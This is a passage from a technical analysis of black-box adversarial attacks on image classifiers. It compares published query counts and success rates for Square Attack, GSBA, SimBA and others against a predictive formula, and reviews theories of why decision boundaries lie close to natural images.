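Reza and colleagues ran Square Attack and their own attack, GSBA, on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, changing only the ℓ2 budget. If halving the budget quadruples the queries needed for every image, quadrupling the query cap should restore the old success rate. The table lists success rates and the query caps at which the attacks reached them.

| Attack and network | Budget 4 | Budget 2 | Budget 1 |
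|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ResNet-50 | 75.2% at 1,000 | 75.8% at 5,000 | 76.1% at 30,000 |
| Square Attack, VGG-16 | 79.2% at 1,000 | 77.7% at 5,000 | 77.8% at 30,000 |
| GSBA, ResNet-50 | 74.9% at 1,000 | 85.3% at 5,000 | 76.8% at 10,000 |
| GSBA, VGG-16 | 85.9% at 1,000 | 91.0% at 5,000 | 83.0% at 10,000 |

The formula predicts that an attack with a quarter of the budget needs 16 times as many queries. Square Attack needed about 30 times as many and GSBA about 10, so the prediction is within a factor of two for both attacks.

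The formula predicts the absolute query counts less accurately. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on half of the images within 1,000 queries at a budget of 2, and within 5,000 at a budget of 1. With r = 0.09, the formula gives 305 and 1,219 directions, so the measured counts are three to four times the predicted ones. SimBA's median query count on ResNet-50 exceeded the prediction by a similar factor.

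Andriushchenko and colleagues made the same kind of comparison under ℓ∞, lowering the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 4/255 with a cap of 10,000 queries. The formula predicts that this 3.2-fold reduction requires about 10 times as many queries.

| Network | Average at 0.05 | Average at 4/255 | Median at 0.05 | Median at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31 | 424 | 1 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 11 | 213 |
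| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 24 | 391 |

The averages rose by factors of 5 to 14, but the medians rose by factors of 16 or more. At the larger budget, the starting stripes and a few squares are enough for a typical image, so the median is a poor measure of how many queries a search needs. At the smaller budget, the attack has to do some searching.

Averages over successful attacks can also hide the effect of the perturbation budget. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) ran a label-only attack on a ResNet-50 with a cap of 1,000 queries. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 5 to 20 increased the success rate from 20.1% to 66.7%, but the average query count for successful attacks fell only from 64 to 55.

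### Stopping at a budget or shrinking the change

Square Attack stops at the first wrong label within its budget, while GSBA looks for the smallest change that produces one. GSBA follows estimated gradients until the label changes, then uses a binary search to return to the boundary. From there it repeatedly measures the boundary's direction with random noise and moves along an arc to a boundary point closer to the original image.

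Andriushchenko and colleagues remark that attacks seeking the smallest change need significantly more queries. Budget slack explains why, since the formula requires nearly all d directions as ε approaches r. The extra queries come from the shorter final perturbation, not from searching for the smallest change. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 1,000 queries, GSBA, which seeks the smallest change, had almost the same success rate on ResNet-50 as Square Attack. With a budget of 1, GSBA did better at every cap.

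The formula also predicts how fast the change should shrink, because the number of queries needed to reach length ε is proportional to 1/ε². GSBA's median length on ResNet-50 was about 2 after 1,000 queries, so the formula predicts a median of about 0.9 after 5,000. By then, 61.4% of the changes were shorter than 1, which is consistent with that prediction.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

An image is usually farther from the region of a chosen class than from the nearest wrong class. When Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on ResNet-50 with pixel directions, the median was 7,038 queries for targeted attacks and 944 for untargeted ones, a ratio of 7.5. With cosine waves, the ratio was 8.3. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports a similar ratio for its own method, which needed 8,001 queries for targeted attacks and 867 for untargeted ones.

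SimBA has no fixed budget, however, and the average length of its changes grew from 3.98 to 9.53 in this comparison. With steps of constant length, its query count is proportional to r, not r². The median query counts therefore suggest that the target class was about 7.5 times as far away, and the squared ratio of the lengths suggests 5.7 times. At a fixed budget, the slack formula would predict 33 to 56 times as many queries for these ratios.

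On Inception v3 with a fixed ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries for untargeted attacks and 4,584 for targeted ones, a factor of 23. The median rose from 24 to 2,859, a factor of 119. The cap was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

For the targeted runs, Andriushchenko and colleagues also used smaller squares and replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy. The margin loss, which compares the target class's score with the highest other score, worked poorly, probably because the highest-scoring other class keeps switching and the attack's changes to the image then cancel each other. With 1,000 classes, the margin loss has many kinks, whereas cross-entropy combines all the scores smoothly, so smoothness does seem to matter here.

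Distance can't fully explain why targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones, because the increase depends on the attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 4 on ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 1,000 queries for about 75% success when untargeted and 30,000 to 40,000 when targeted. GSBA needed 1,000 when untargeted and a little over 10,000 when targeted. If distance were the only factor, the ratio would be the same for both attacks.

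Curvature of the decision boundary is one possible reason. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) treat the boundary as flat for untargeted attacks in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. They argue that this approximation fails for targeted attacks, which start from a distant image of the target class, so their targeted attack measures the boundary's direction again at each new point. GSBA also remeasures the direction, which may make it less sensitive to curvature. But it searches only low frequencies as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

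A cleaner test by Reza and colleagues varied only the choice of target. They attacked an Inception v3 that labels several objects per picture, using 100 images, an ℓ2 budget of 4 and a cap of 10,000 queries. GSBA succeeded on 81% of images when the target was the highest-scoring wrong label, 41% when it was a random label, and 15% when it was the lowest-scoring label. With 20,000 queries, success on the lowest-scoring label rose to 42%, so it needed about twice as many queries as a random label. By the slack formula, the lowest-scoring label would be about 1.4 times as far away as a random one.

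### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training should move the boundary away, which raises the query count, and make the loss smoother, which lowers it. Shifting gradient energy to low frequencies can offset only a limited increase in distance. If the 2,352 lowest-frequency waves already hold about 40% of an ordinary ResNet-50's gradient energy, training can at most raise their share to 100%, a factor of 2.5, which makes up for a boundary 1.6 times as far away.

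In the most closely matched comparison, adversarial training had almost no effect on query counts. In tests by Yan and colleagues, Bandits averaged 887 queries on an ordinary Inception v3 and 931 on an adversarially trained one, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. This is weak evidence about stronger training, because early ImageNet versions of adversarial training may have moved the decision boundary very little relative to such a large budget.

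Reza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception v3 with ℓ2 budgets, using 100 images. At a budget of 2 and a cap of 5,000 queries, Square Attack fooled the model on 80% of the images, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Targeted attacks were much harder. With 10,000 queries, Square Attack reached 27% on the Inception v3 at a budget of 8, compared with 60.1% on the ResNet-50 at a budget of only 6. The two models also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to adversarial training alone.

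The main effect of greater robustness is that many images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. SignHunter left the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network 47.2% accurate, only 1.5 percentage points more than a white-box attack did. Under the linear model, 5,000 queries are enough to test about 2,500 groups of signs and achieve √(2,500/3,072), or 90%, of the largest possible drop. SignHunter should then fail only on images whose distance to the decision boundary is more than 90% of the perturbation budget, which is consistent with the 1.5-point gap.

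Counting queries only for successful attacks can make a robust network look easy to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The successful attacks took a median of 52 queries, but the network still classified 87% of the images correctly, so the median describes only the few images near the decision boundary.

The same network shows that adversarial training doesn't always make the loss easier to search. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and a cap of 10,000 queries, its remaining accuracy was 16.7% against Square Attack, 80.1% against Bandits and 87.6% against SimBA. An MNIST image has 784 values, so 10,000 queries could measure the full gradient 12 times, and a shortage of queries can't explain why Bandits and SimBA failed so often. Projected gradient descent had exact gradients and 100 random starts but still left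 accuracy at 59.8%, so the local gradients must have been misleading.

### From 784 values to 150,528

The worst-case bounds grow in proportion to d, the number of values in an image, so they are 49 times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks, SimBA's median was 297 queries on CIFAR-10 and 7,038 on ImageNet, a factor of 24. If boundary distances were equal, SimBA's formula would predict a factor of √49, or 7. To account for the remaining factor of 3.4, the target classes' boundaries would have to be farther away on ImageNet. That is plausible, but the networks also differ in number of classes and training data.

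When the limit applies to each pixel value, the slack formula does not contain d. Shukla and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 70.4% of CIFAR-10 images and on 44.3% to 78.5% of ImageNet images, depending on the network. On MNIST it succeeded on 90.4%, but with a budget of 0.3. The larger ImageNet images were no harder overall than those in CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the formula. Low frequencies could also explain this result, because the attack searches low-resolution patterns with at most 972 free values on ImageNet.

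*GreedyPixel* (2025) provides a more direct test by varying the resolution while keeping the ℓ∞ budget at 4/255. As resolution increased, the success rate approached 100% without a query cap but fell with one. GreedyPixel works through the image pixel by pixel in order of importance. Under ℓ∞, a linear loss drops roughly in proportion to the number of values changed, so the attack must change a fixed fraction of the image, and the number of queries grows with d even if the gradient is just as favourable. An attack that changes the whole image at every step avoids this growth.

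### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tested Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack averaged 221 queries (median 31) on Inception v3 and 204 queries (median 102) on the transformer ViT-B/16. It succeeded on at least 99.6% of the images for each model.

A typical image took three times as many queries on the transformer, although the averages were about equal. The hardest 5% of images on Inception v3 averaged 2,779 queries and contributed about 139 of that model's overall average of 221. The paper attributes the transformer's higher median to the starting stripes, which work well on convolutional networks. The frequency evidence fits this explanation, since the stripes can change at every pixel from left to right and transformers respond more to patterns that change more slowly across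 the image.

Older results suggest that transformers and CNNs differ in boundary distance. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that attacks on transformers needed more queries on average, succeeded less often, and produced larger changes to the image. The slack explanation predicts more queries if the boundary is farther away. But *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) cites later work showing that transformers are not necessarily more robust and can be very sensitive to changes in individual patches.

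Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area. Square Attack averaged 48 to 86 queries on them, compared with 73 on ResNet-50. The argument for squares depends on the filters being compact, which doesn't seem to be essential to the attack's speed.

The slack formula predicts a larger difference between convolutional networks than attacks have shown. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, it predicts 16 times as many directions on Inception v3 as on ResNet-50, because both the distance r and the input dimension d are larger. Square Attack's median query count was only 2.3 times as high on Inception v3 (385 against 170), and Bandits' was 1.7 times as high (660 against 392). The two distances come from different papers, and the one for Inception v3 comes from older attacks that may have overestimated it. To match the measured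 ratios, that distance would have to be roughly 0.09 to 0.10 instead of 0.27.

### Scores or labels only

Far from the decision boundary, small changes to an image don't change its label, so querying them provides no information about the slope. At the boundary, each label provides one bit. If the boundary is flat, relying on these labels multiplies the query count by π/2, the same factor as keeping only the signs of measured slopes. Finding the boundary takes some additional queries.

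Reza and colleagues isolated the effect of using scores instead of only labels in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 images. They combined GSBA's search with different gradient estimates and started every version from the same boundary points. With the same number of queries, all the versions that used scores found smaller changes than the label-only version. The π/2 calculation also leaves out another disadvantage of labels. A change can raise the target's score while a third class stays on top, and a label-only attack then counts that change as a step in the wrong direction.

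Scores don't guarantee a better search. When the goal was to make several chosen classes the top predictions at once, simply adding up their probabilities worked worse than using labels.

In comparisons between published attacks, those that see only labels use far more queries than those that see scores. Guo and colleagues list averages of 30,000 to 123,407 queries for three label-only attacks, against 1,665 for SimBA, which uses scores. The algorithms also differ in many other ways, so most of that gap may have other causes.

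The attack by Shukla and colleagues uses even less information. Its objective is −1 for every query that leaves the label unchanged, so until the attack succeeds, the attacker learns only which points have failed. It still fooled a ResNet-50 on 67.5% of images under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with an average of 46 queries and no estimate of the gradient.

Such a blind search needs a single guess to be aligned enough, whereas an attacker with scores can add up many weak directions. In the linear model with r = 0.09, a random perturbation of ℓ2 length 20 has about a 4% chance of fooling a ResNet-50. The chance falls to about 1 in 4,000 at length 10 and is practically zero at length 5. For low-frequency perturbations, using the earlier estimate of their energy, the chances at these three lengths are about 37%, 25% and 8%.

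The measured success rates after 1,000 queries were 66.7%, 37.2% and 20.1%. They decline much more gently than expected from random noise, but they are still lower than the low-frequency model predicts. At length 20, with 972 dimensions each, cosine waves succeeded on 64.4% of images and random directions on 33.3%. Scores still help a great deal at tight budgets. After 1,000 queries, Square Attack reached 75.2% at a budget of 4, while the blind search reached 20.1% at a budget of 5.

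### Missing experiments

For adversarial training, the most useful experiment would compare an ordinary network with a strongly adversarially trained one of the same architecture, setting each image's perturbation budget to ten times its distance from the attacked network's decision boundary. The slack explanation then predicts equal query counts. If the robust network needed fewer queries, the reason would have to be smoothness or low frequencies. Running NES with both ordinary and low-frequency noise would help distinguish these two.

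The same matching would improve the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. Square Attack would also need a starting pattern that doesn't favour either type, or the median query count would again depend mostly on the attack's first few queries.

A resolution study should use the same photographs, train one architecture at several image sizes, and measure r at each size. If doubling the width and height adds no useful detail and the network just averages the extra pixels, an attack that adds independent noise to each pixel would need four times as many queries under a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value. An attack that enlarges a small noise image would need no more queries than before. The difference between the two attacks would be smaller if the network had learned to use the new fine detail.

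For labels, GSBA's controlled comparison should be repeated with untargeted attacks at several budgets, measuring query counts at equal success rates. A ratio near 1.6 at every budget would support the explanation that the boundary is flat. A ratio that rose with distance from the original image would suggest that the boundary is curved or that third classes interfere. Repeating the test on a two-class network would rule out interference from third classes.

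## What low query counts imply about network geometry

The slack formula also works backwards. If an attack succeeds after measuring k random directions within an ℓ2 budget ε, the boundary distance should be about

r ≈ ε · √(k/d)

An attack that succeeds with 376 directions and a perturbation budget of 5 suggests that the decision boundary is about 0.25 away from a 224 × 224 colour image. Low query counts are much weaker evidence that the loss is nearly linear as far as the budget reaches, or that gradients change direction slowly.

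### How close the boundary is

A successful attack by itself shows only that r is no larger than the change it made. The estimate of 0.25 assumes that the search directions were no better than random. If a search restricted to a low-frequency subspace also needed 376 directions, but the restriction had cut that number eightfold, r would be about 0.71.

White-box measurements are better evidence of how close the decision boundary is. Jetley and colleagues ran DeepFool on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the images had an average length of 26,799 and the perturbations an average length of 64, which is 419 times shorter. DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary, so the true ratio may be higher. The boundary is very close to the images, and the measured ratio is near the square root of the input dimension, √d, which is 393 for this network.

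### Whether the loss has to be linear

SimBA, Square Attack and SignHunter check only whether a change lowers the loss. Replacing the loss L with L³ would not change their decisions or their query counts, even though L³ is not linear where L is. The counts therefore can't show how steadily the scores change on the way to the boundary.

Attacks that measure slopes reveal more about a network's geometry, but random directions mostly miss strong curvature that is confined to a few directions. Suppose the loss is 0.09, its gradient has length 1, and its second derivative is 1 along 100 directions and 0 along the other 150,428. A random perturbation of length 5 then raises the loss by only ½ · 5² · 100/150,528, or about 0.008, on average, so an attack would need about a fifth more queries than on a linear loss.

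Low query counts don't require gradients to turn slowly. Suppose the gradient keeps a length of 1 but turns by 90 degrees after every step of length 0.01. After 100 downhill steps the loss has fallen by 1, just as it would with a constant gradient. If the steps are all perpendicular to each other, the image has moved only 0.1 instead of 1. Each turn would make the estimate stored by Bandits useless, but it wouldn't affect NES, which estimates the gradient anew at each step. The evidence that gradients turn slowly is the cosine of 0.9 that Ilyas and colleagues measured directly.

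### Random weights put the boundary nearby

A linear classifier with random weights already has a nearby boundary. If its output is w·x, the boundary is |w·x|/|w| away from x, which is the length of x times the cosine between w and x. In d dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√d, so

r ≈ |x|/√d

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is about 0.5 for a typical photograph on the 0–1 scale, whatever its resolution. With a limit of 0.05 per value, k ≈ (r/e)² gives about 100 directions for both small and large images. An attack on a classifier that has learned nothing would therefore also need few queries. The scaling may also help explain why the CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50 in the earlier table have the same boundary distance, although that distance, 0.09, is well below 0.5.

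*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extends this result to random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most choices of weights, following the gradient for a distance of about |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. The proof takes an image of length √d, for which the output is at most about √(ln d). Over a distance of that order, so few neurons switch off that the gradient's length stays above a constant. The output therefore keeps falling at or above a fixed rate until it crosses zero, even if the gradient changes direction on the way.

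*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) relies on these networks being nearly linear. For an image of length √d and a smooth activation function, the output and its gradient both have a size of about 1, while the largest second derivative is only about 1/√d. The gradient therefore changes substantially only over distances comparable to the image's length, so a single gradient step of length about 1 flips the output's sign. The paper also proves a similar result for wide ReLU networks.

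By this scaling, changing every pixel value in a photograph by 0.05, a perturbation with about a tenth of the image's norm, would change the gradient by only about a tenth. Trained networks seem to be less linear than that, since one-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3 have a cosine similarity of 0.13.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the |x|/√d scaling for deeper networks, again because these networks are nearly linear. They also showed that sufficiently deep random networks compute an almost constant function, so nearby boundaries aren't inevitable. These results describe growth rates, and the proof requires every layer to have at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. If ℓ = 1, C = 1 and D = 150,528, the minimum is about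 10²⁵⁸ units.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions and drops the restriction on width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks, but there d is the number of channels at each position, which is only three for a colour image. With d = 3, the guaranteed probability is zero until the perturbation is more than twice as long as the image, so this theorem doesn't explain why photographs are close to a boundary.

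Even in an untrained network with random weights, gradients at different inputs can share a direction. Bubeck and colleagues note that, in a two-layer ReLU network of this kind, one fixed attack direction works for every input. It is the sum of all the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, while the gradient at a particular image includes only the active neurons. If half of the neurons are active, the cosine between the gradient and the fixed direction is about √½, so that direction accounts for about half of the gradient's squared length. The gradient covariance then has an effective rank of about 2.

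### Image size and the effect of training

Training should make the weights depend on the images, so a theorem about random weights may not apply to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on MNIST, with networks of 2 to 8 layers trained to separate odd digits from even ones. They scaled the images to length 28, which makes |x|/√d equal to 1, and found adversarial examples within a few units of most images. This result fits the theory, but they tested only one input size.

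In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied how vulnerability changes with the number of input values, d. Standard initialization gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron. They showed that the derivative with respect to each input value then has a size of about 1/√d. The gradient's ℓ2 length doesn't depend on d, but the sum of its absolute entries grows as √d, and so does the damage from changing every input value by a fixed amount.

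"First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs still grew as √d after training, where d is the number of inputs, although accuracy didn't depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, at high enough strength, removed it. Shrinking 256-pixel ImageNet photographs gave a similar dependence on size.

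If the ℓ2 length of the gradient stays constant as images grow, r should too, so the number of directions needed for a fixed change e per value, (r/e)², doesn't change. Larger images are then more vulnerable to a white-box attacker, but a black-box attacker doesn't need fewer directions because there are more dimensions to search. If strong adversarial training stops vulnerability from growing with image size, r increases as √d. An attack with independent noise at each pixel would then need 64 times as many directions for a 256×256 image as for a 32×32 one.

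Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues object in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that the size experiment used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input using the mean and variance of a batch of images. When they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, vulnerability no longer depended on input dimension. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding batch normalization lowered a network's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 22.0% to 1.6%.

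The replacement changes two things, so we can't tell which one matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also found that regularization weakens the effect. Both results suggest that the growth with image size comes from how people train networks and isn't a necessary property of high-dimensional inputs. Networks without batch normalization are still vulnerable, though. An attack reduced the top-five accuracy of one, an ImageNet VGG-16, from 90.4% to 32.8%.

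### Weights that training never changes

If the top-left pixel were black in every training image, ordinary gradient descent would never change the first-layer weights on that pixel. They would keep their random starting values, so brightening the pixel would still affect the output. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) generalize this observation to data that leave q of the d input dimensions unused.

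Their network has one hidden layer, and only that layer's weights are trained. Each update adds multiples of training images to a neuron's weight vector, so it can't alter the part of the vector perpendicular to all of them. The input gradient is a weighted sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and therefore contains these random leftovers. If a fraction p of the neurons is active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

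√(pq/(2d))

With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, that is 0.47, compared with about 0.71 for the whole gradient before training.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby decision boundary, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation from the weight components outside the data subspace, which training leaves unchanged. The same direction works for every image in the subspace, though the length needed varies. The proof requires many more dimensions outside the subspace than neurons, which limits the network to about 200 hidden neurons for a 224 × 224 colour image.

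This mechanism could explain both results about image size. Copying each CIFAR-10 pixel into an 8 × 8 block leaves 63 of every 64 dimensions unused, so most of the gradient could be left over from initialization. Weight decay shrinks unused weights along with the others. If it removes 0.005% per step, less than 1% of their initial size remains after 100,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues also found that smaller starting weights moved the boundary farther from the data. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made perturbations outside the data subspace longer but had almost no effect on those inside it.

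The evidence from photographs is less favourable. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies, and it became largely insensitive to those frequencies, although leftover weights should have kept it sensitive. Shared convolutional filters or weight decay might explain this. On ImageNet, the lowest-frequency 1.6% of waves seem to hold about 40% of a ResNet-50's gradient energy. Random leftover weights can't explain that concentration, because they would spread energy evenly over the unused dimensions, which for photographs are mostly high-frequency.

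### Rival pictures of the boundary

The dimpled manifold account, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, also places adversarial examples off the data manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved surface on or near which real images lie. In the experiments behind the account, as Melamed and colleagues describe them, the decision boundary stays close to this surface, so a small step perpendicular to the surface can cross the boundary. Small dimples in the boundary put the training images on the correct sides.

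Accounts based on superposition focus instead on how the network represents features. A layer with n dimensions can represent many more than n features if few are active at once, but their directions must overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that networks learn to suppress the small interference that ordinary images cause, while an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker changes each one's activation by 0.05. Their combined effect on the target is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign, but typically about 0.05 if the signs are random.

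*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models and on public datasets, but it uses gradient-based attacks, which don't produce black-box query counts. Superposition isn't necessary for an attack to succeed with few queries, since a random linear classifier has only one feature and its decision boundary is just as close to the inputs.

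None of these accounts predicts a query count without a measured r, but some predict which search directions should help.

| Account | Why the boundary is close | Where a search should do best |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | the gradient is unrelated to the image | along directions shared by all images, if the attacker knows them |
| leftover weights | training doesn't change weights outside the data subspace | outside the data subspace |
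| dimpled manifold | the boundary runs alongside the images | perpendicular to the manifold |
| classification directions (Jetley and colleagues) | small movements along the features the network uses change the class | along those features |
| superposition | small overlaps between features add up | no clear prediction for a blind search |

Avoiding the directions in which images vary most could save only a small share of queries. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance between images, so searching only the other 2,856 would reduce the number of directions by at most 7%. Searching along directions that affect the classification could save far more.

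Another result from Jetley and colleagues falls between these views. They shrank AlexNet's 227-pixel images to 100 pixels and enlarged them again, which keeps about 19% of the dimensions. Judging by the average lengths, this kept 94% of the images' squared length and 35% of the perturbations'. The perturbations were therefore coarser than random noise, but most of their energy was in fine detail, where photographs have little. Coarse patterns needn't resemble real images, so the 35% doesn't measure how much of the perturbations lies on the manifold.

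Other theories attribute nearby boundaries to the distribution of the data, regardless of the classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues prove this for images spread uniformly through a bounded decision region. In high dimensions, nearly all of such a region's volume is close to its surface, so a random perturbation of length about |x|/√d moves almost every image out of it, and an attacker would need hardly any queries. But in Tsuzuku and Sato's tests on real photographs, random noise more than ten times that long changed only 8% to 12% of the labels.

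### Few directions, or directions on the data manifold

An attack can succeed with few queries even when adversarial directions span the whole input space. For a linear loss in 150,528 dimensions and a budget of 10r, only about one random direction in 10³²⁹ is adversarial, but together these directions span all 150,528 dimensions. Almost any random 2,000-dimensional subspace contains one.

Fawzi and colleagues restricted a perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes. These combinations covered only about one dimension in 228, yet they included a change that altered the label and was too faint to see. There is no reason to think the network was especially sensitive to those words.

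Low query counts also don't show whether adversarial directions lie on the data manifold. When a CIFAR-10 attack estimates the gradient from 100 random directions, only about 3% of the estimate's squared length lies along the true gradient, and the rest is spread almost evenly over all dimensions. If we treat the manifold as the 216-dimensional subspace, it contains about 10% of the perturbation's squared length when the true gradient lies entirely inside it and 7% when the gradient lies entirely outside. The attack uses the same number of queries in both cases.

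Restricting the search to those 216 dimensions would give a clearer answer. With a budget of 10r and a linear loss, the attack would need about 2 directions if the gradient lay entirely within that subspace, and about 31 if it were spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. If the subspace held less than 1% of the gradient's squared length, the attack would fail however many queries it made.
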